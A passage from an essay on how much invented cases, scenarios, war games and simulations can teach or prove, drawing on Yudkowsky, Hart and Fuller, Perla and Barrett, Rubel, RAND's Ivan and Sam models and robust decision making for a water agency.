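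March and colleagues distinguish agreeing on what an event means from interpreting it correctly. Staff who all draw the same lesson from an event can act together, but the lesson may be wrong. March and colleagues don't promise that the methods they describe will produce either agreement or valid knowledge. An invented case makes it easier to agree on a mistake, since everyone has read the same story and nobody will discover a new fact about it.

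### Films as history

Yudkowsky's main concern was that people discussing artificial intelligence kept bringing up films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. He thought they treated the films as something like "an illustrative historical case", even though they didn't believe the films were predictions. It was as though the events had happened on another planet and might happen again here.

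He had two main objections. The first was that storytellers choose events that will hold an audience, so films rarely show humans suddenly going extinct with nobody left to fight back, even if that is more probable than a heroic victory. The second was that even an author who ignored the audience would have to commit to one sequence of events, down to the weapon the hero carries, whereas a forecaster can give one outcome a probability of 30 per cent and another 20.

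A film also lets people skip most of the work of finding the right answer. Suppose a question has 1,024 equally likely answers, and each useful piece of evidence rules out half of the remaining ones. Eight pieces of evidence reduce the list to four answers, and two more leave one. Someone who begins by asking whether a particular film is right has picked out one answer without any of that evidence. The discussion then looks nearly finished, because only a yes or a no seems to be missing.

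Planners choose their scenarios for better reasons than filmmakers do, but their readers can also make the mistake of counting a story as an observation of how often something happens or what normally follows from it. Avoiding invented cases altogether can't be the remedy, because a story may bring up a possibility that nobody in the room had thought of. Yudkowsky comes close to suggesting that remedy when he says that borrowed stories stop people using their own imaginations.

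### What the author can still discover

An invented case contains its author's assumptions, but the author may not have noticed everything that follows from them, as Schelling found when he moved stars and zeros along a line. Suppose the water company's emergency plan relies on a local contractor to send fitters to reopen Station A, and the hospital's plan relies on the same contractor to repair its boilers. Each plan looks sensible on its own, but someone writing a scenario in which a storm damages both sites has to say where the fitters are at midnight, and finds that the contractor has only one team on call.

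The conflict is real even though the storm is invented, because the two plans and the contractor's staffing are real. If the author had also made up the hospital's plan, they would have learned only about their own story. We can learn about the world from an invented case when its author puts facts about the world into it, but what we learn is only as reliable as those facts.

Other people can supply the facts too. Rubel describes a game about domestic emergencies in which officials from an American state learned that they had to request federal help formally rather than expect it to arrive. The disaster was imaginary, but someone in the room knew the actual rule.

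### Practice, vocabulary and hypotheticals

Law teachers use invented cases to find hidden assumptions in rules. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it isn't clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. In reply, Lon Fuller asked whether the rule would cover a working military truck that local patriots want to put on a pedestal as a war memorial. A student who would allow the truck has probably assumed that the rule is meant to prevent noise and danger, rather than to keep out everything people call a vehicle.

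An invented case may be better than a real one for teaching a legal rule, because the teacher can change a single fact and ask whether the answer changes. The students are studying the rule, and they have all of it in front of them. But the teacher makes up the facts, so students don't learn how hard it can be to establish what happened, and the case doesn't show how a court would decide.

Cases can also give a group a shared vocabulary. Kahn and Wiener mention that a scenario can become a "named" possibility that people refer to later. After discussing the water-supply story, engineers might say "another cracked casing" about any repair that turns out to need a part nobody stocks. This saves explanation, but after using the phrase for a year, they may think the problem is more common than it is.

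There is good evidence that people can learn from cases written for teaching. In *Analogical Encoding Facilitates Knowledge Transfer in Negotiation* (1999), Jeffrey Loewenstein, Leigh Thompson and Dedre Gentner gave management students two short cases that illustrated the same bargaining strategy. Students who compared the cases were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy in a later negotiation as students who read them separately. The experiment doesn't show that invented cases teach better than real ones, but it suggests that a teacher with only one case, real or invented, should write a second for students to compare with the first.

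The evidence for rehearsal is stronger, at least in surgery. Neal Seymour and colleagues trained half of 16 surgical residents on a simulator that had no gallbladder, only simple computer-generated shapes to grasp and burn. All 16 then helped to remove a gallbladder from a real patient, and reviewers who didn't know which residents had used the simulator watched the videotapes. *Virtual Reality Training Improves Operating Room Performance* (2002) reports an average of 1.19 errors per operation for residents with simulator training and 7.38 for the others. The sample was small, but the difference was large.

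In 2011, David Cook and colleagues reviewed 609 studies of simulation in medical education. Simulation training had large effects on knowledge and skills and moderate effects on patients when compared with no training, but many other kinds of training would also be better than none.

Researchers can test simulator-trained surgeons in the operating theatre, where the simulator's designers don't control the test. Nobody can check in the same way whether a game about a nuclear crisis has made a president better at handling one. Practice in a faulty simulation can also teach bad habits. Perla and Barrett (1985), in *An Introduction to Wargaming and Its Uses*, point out that communications in naval games are usually very reliable and that the enemy seldom interferes with them. An officer who learned to command in such games might expect the same at sea. Rubel adds that players are too aggressive,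 because nobody will die and no "tomorrow" follows the last move. In Cold War games, players often lost their amphibious ships after leaving them in exposed positions.

### Five marks of rigorous analysis

A lesson can be useful even when the case behind it proves nothing. Brewer (1974), in *Gaming*, observes that people don't judge a game meant to teach a skill as harshly as one meant to test a theory. The stricter standard applies once someone uses an invented case as evidence about the world. A rigorous analysis should then have most of these features:

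1. Independent data. Some of the evidence comes from outside the author's own beliefs.
2. A known way of selecting cases. Readers can tell how the author chose them and what the author left out.
3. An error rate. Someone has counted how often the method gives wrong answers.
4. Reproducibility. Other people who follow the same procedure get the same result.
5. Exposure to refutation. Some possible result would make the analyst give up the conclusion.

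Historical case studies don't have all five features either. Historians can't run the Cuban Missile Crisis again, and they often choose cases because they are famous. But a real case at least supplies independent data. A single written scenario normally has none of the five when someone offers it as evidence of what usually happens. It works better as an answer to a claim that something is impossible, because a critic can refute the scenario by showing that one step would fail.

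### War games as evidence

War games need a separate test because the author doesn't write the whole story. Perla and Barrett define a war game as a model of warfare, without real forces, in which players on opposing sides make decisions that affect events and are affected by them. They wrote for the Center for Naval Analyses, which advises the US Navy, when "We proved that in the wargame" was becoming a common remark in defence circles. They replied that wargaming is "not analysis in the usual sense", since they took analysis to mean the rigorous, quantitative dissection of a problem.

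The players are a source of independent data. A designer who expects Red to attack from the north may watch the Red team attack from the south, which rereading the scenario would not have revealed. For this reason Rubel calls the record of a game "artificial military history" and wants analysts to study it as historians would, by tracing why the players acted as they did. He doesn't count an event as a game if it produces only opinions. Insiders call such an event a BOGSAT ("bunch of guys sitting around a table").

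When analysts combine several games, the data are less independent than they look. Rubel describes a military organisation that gave a finding more weight each time it came up in another game. The same senior experts kept attending, so the organisation was partly counting the same opinions again. Combining events across games can also mislead. If several ships of one type sink in two games, the type may look vulnerable even though the umpires in one game sank the ships deliberately to see how headquarters would handle the reports.

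How much a result means also depends on who decided it. In what Rubel calls a rigidly assessed game, the rules, the dice and the players' moves determine what happens. In a freely assessed game, umpires may need a certain situation by the afternoon, so they work backwards and decide what must have happened in the morning. Rubel thinks such games can still expose flaws in a plan but can't show who would win.

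War games also do badly on reproducibility. Perla and Barrett write that nobody can refight a game and change only the random numbers, because the players would make different decisions. If the same people play again, they have learned from the first game, as a 1966 article in the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings* noted. Most games take place only once, so luck can decide the result. In one that Rubel describes, a small Red force scored a hit only on a one or a two with a ten-sided die, and crushed a larger Blue fleet after a run of lucky rolls. The chance of five hits in a row is

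0.2⁵ = 0.00032,

or about 1 in 3,000. In a game with a hundred such rolls, a run of five somewhere is much more likely, at about 1 in 40, but it would still be a poor reason to redesign a fleet. A Blue player complained that it was "a dice game, not a capabilities game".

### Ivan and Sam

RAND researchers tried to fix these problems by replacing the human players with computer models. Davis and Winnefeld (1983), in *The Rand Strategy Assessment Center*, complained that war games with human teams were typically slow, undisciplined and unreproducible, and narrow because each covered only one scenario. They were developing models of the American, Soviet and other governments. Analysts could choose among several versions of the Soviet model (Ivan 1, Ivan 2 and so on) and the American model (Sam 1, Sam 2 and so on), and simulate many wars with different assumptions. The models could make mistakes,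 since Ivan's plans might be based on false assumptions about Sam.

This improves reproducibility and makes the selection of cases clearer, but it gives up the independent decisions that made games more informative than scenarios. Ivan 2 can surprise its programmers, but only because they hadn't seen what followed from their own rules. If they were wrong about Soviet leaders, every run will repeat the mistake. The *Proceedings* article had warned that a programmer who makes basic decisions without consulting a commander introduces his own bias into the play. Davis and Winnefeld would reply that written rules can at least be inspected. That is true, and it is a real advantage over a colonel's unexplained hunch.

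Perla and Barrett doubted that an automated system of this kind was still a war game. They also quoted their colleague Frederick Thompson, who argued against using games to produce numbers. If a game's mathematical models are good, an analyst can run them in an office and get the same evidence more easily. If they are bad, or nobody knows how good they are, the game may produce misleading evidence. This argument is sound for questions such as how many missiles a ship can stop. It doesn't apply to what a captain will do when only two missiles are left, which is the kind of question Perla and Barrett thought games were for. They wanted people to use games to investigate processes and raise questions, and to look for many of the answers by other means.

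Rubel makes a bolder claim for games, arguing that some problems of war are so poorly defined that only a game can clarify them. He calls the resulting knowledge "indicative", meaning that it points to possibilities and to possible causes and effects. This is a reasonable description of what a good game offers, but a game isn't reliable just because no better method exists. Rubel concedes much of this when he says that gamers have no accepted standards for telling a valid game from an expensive and worthless one.

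### Do games get the answer right?

Defenders of war games often quote Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the American Pacific Fleet in the Second World War. He wrote in 1965 that officers at the Naval War College had played the war with Japan in so many ways that nothing in it surprised them except the kamikaze attacks. This is weak evidence that the games were accurate. If officers play a war in hundreds of ways, some game will resemble almost anything that happens later, but nobody could have known beforehand which one. Nimitz's remark is better evidence about teaching, because it suggests that games prepare people.

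Kesten Green measured the accuracy of a simpler kind of game in *Forecasting Decisions in Conflict Situations* (2002). He used six real conflicts, disguised so that participants wouldn't recognise them. Some participants predicted the outcome using their own judgement, and others role-played the two sides. On average, 28 per cent of the predictions from judgement alone were correct, compared with 64 per cent from role-playing. Game theorists got 37 per cent right.

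This is impressive, and it shows that we can measure the error rate of games by testing them against real outcomes. But six conflicts are a small sample, and participants chose from short lists of decisions. The figures may not apply to a naval war with dozens of decisions in a row, or to the first use of nuclear weapons, for which there are no past cases to disguise.

An error rate also helps only if people will accept an unwelcome result. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese officers played through their plan in a war game, and a dice roll sank one of their carriers. The umpires put it back in the game. Rubel defends this decision, which historians have often cited as proof of arrogance, because bombers flying level had rarely hit ships and the roll had given a very unlikely result. He finds a more serious failure in the same game, when someone asked what would happen if American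 carriers ambushed the Japanese fleet while it was attacking Midway. The planners seem to have ignored the question, and didn't even order more searches in the direction such an ambush would come from. In the battle, American carriers did attack from that direction and sank four Japanese carriers.

Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the enemy side in the American exercise Millennium Challenge 2002 and sank or crippled many major American ships, according to the annotated bibliography at opanalytics.ca. An umpire refloated the ships, and Van Riper later resigned his command because the organisers wouldn't let him play freely. Refloating a fleet can be sensible if hundreds of people have come to practise the later stages of a campaign, but an American victory in the game is then not evidence that the fleet would win.

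### A scenario for every weapon

DeWeerd's warning about scenarios written to make a weapon look good is hard to apply, because an honest attempt to examine the weapon can produce the same document. An advocate can make the weapon look good just by choosing a case that favors it, without including anything false or implausible, and a reader can't see why the author chose that case.

Suppose an air force can buy either 20 expensive interceptors or 60 cheap ones for the same money. The expensive aircraft are better in a single large battle, but there are too few of them to defend many places at once. These invented figures show how many of 30 attacking bombers each force would stop:

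| | Bombers use one route | Bombers use six routes |
|---|---|---|
| **20 expensive interceptors** | 24 | 10 |
| **60 cheap interceptors** | 15 | 21 |

Both attacks are plausible. The company that makes the expensive interceptor can present a careful scenario with one route, and its rival can present an equally careful one with six. If p is the probability that an attack uses one route, the expensive force stops more bombers on average only if

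24p + 10(1 − p) > 15p + 21(1 − p),

which means that p must be greater than 0.55. A briefing that contains only the one-route attack never states this condition, but its recommendation depends on it if the aim is to stop as many bombers as possible on average.

Rubel saw something similar at a large Naval War College game in 2000, which was meant to explore rapid decision-making by commanders linked through computer networks. A small group of experts played the national leadership, and the game's directors pressed them to decide quickly and aggressively. This allowed the commanders to strike first and win an overwhelming victory. The conclusion afterwards was that fast, networked command was a very good thing. Rubel thought the unrealistic leadership made this conclusion invalid, since real leaders might have taken so long to authorise an attack that the commanders' speed wouldn't have mattered.

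Perla and Barrett warn that advocacy can shape a game even when it is unintentional, and they want players to demand an explanation whenever events go against their expectations. Rubel recommends disinterested sponsors and analysts. He distrusts contractors who hope for another contract, and he wants the staff of gaming centres protected from dismissal when a game gives an uncomfortable result. Planners could also take two easier precautions. They could fix the scenarios before anyone knows how each weapon performs in them, and they could let the supporters of each weapon write a scenario for the other weapons.

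### Running a plan through many futures

Even if the air force has no idea how likely a one-route attack is, it can still use the table to check whether each force is good enough in both attacks. If it needs to stop at least 15 bombers, the cheap interceptors do so in both attacks, but the expensive ones fail against the six-route attack.

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND developed this approach for much larger problems in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). In robust decision making, as the method is now known, analysts start with a plan and a computer model of the situation. They list the factors that nobody can predict with confidence and choose a range of values for each. The computer then combines values from these ranges into hundreds or thousands of futures and calculates how the plan performs in each. Analysts look for what the failures have in common,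 change the plan to deal with those conditions and test it again. They want a plan that does acceptably well across many futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one.

In a 2010 paper, Lempert and David Groves applied the method to a real water agency, the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which serves a dry region east of Los Angeles. The agency already had a long-term plan. In the computer runs, the plan could lead to high costs if rainfall dropped sharply, climate change cut imported water by more than expected, and less rain soaked into the region's groundwater. Allowing the agency to adapt the plan as conditions changed eliminated 72 per cent of the high-cost outcomes. A more ambitious strategy eliminated more than 80 per cent. Under this strategy, the agency would expand its groundwater storage and water recycling sooner, watch the balance of supply and demand,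 and invest in efficiency and storm-water capture if it saw a shortage coming.

These futures are all invented cases, but a stated procedure generated them, so critics can see how the analysts selected them and anyone with the model can repeat the calculation. The people who proposed a plan can also see it fail. The only independent data are the measurements that go into the model, and the model has no known error rate until someone compares its results with what happens.

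The percentages are shares of computer runs, not probabilities. Suppose a simpler plan fails whenever rainfall drops by more than 10 per cent. If analysts spread their futures evenly from a 20 per cent drop to a 20 per cent rise, the plan fails in a quarter of them. If they extend the range to a 40 per cent drop, it fails in half, although neither the plan nor the climate has changed. The condition for failure is more useful because it is the same in both analyses, and a manager can compare it with the best available climate forecasts.

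The Inland Empire runs don't show how likely the dry futures are or whether the model describes the groundwater correctly. An earthquake that breaks an aqueduct can't appear in any run unless someone puts earthquakes into the model. The ambitious strategy also depends on managers noticing a coming shortage and finding the money in time. Modelers can assume they will, but a game with the real managers would better show where they might hesitate.
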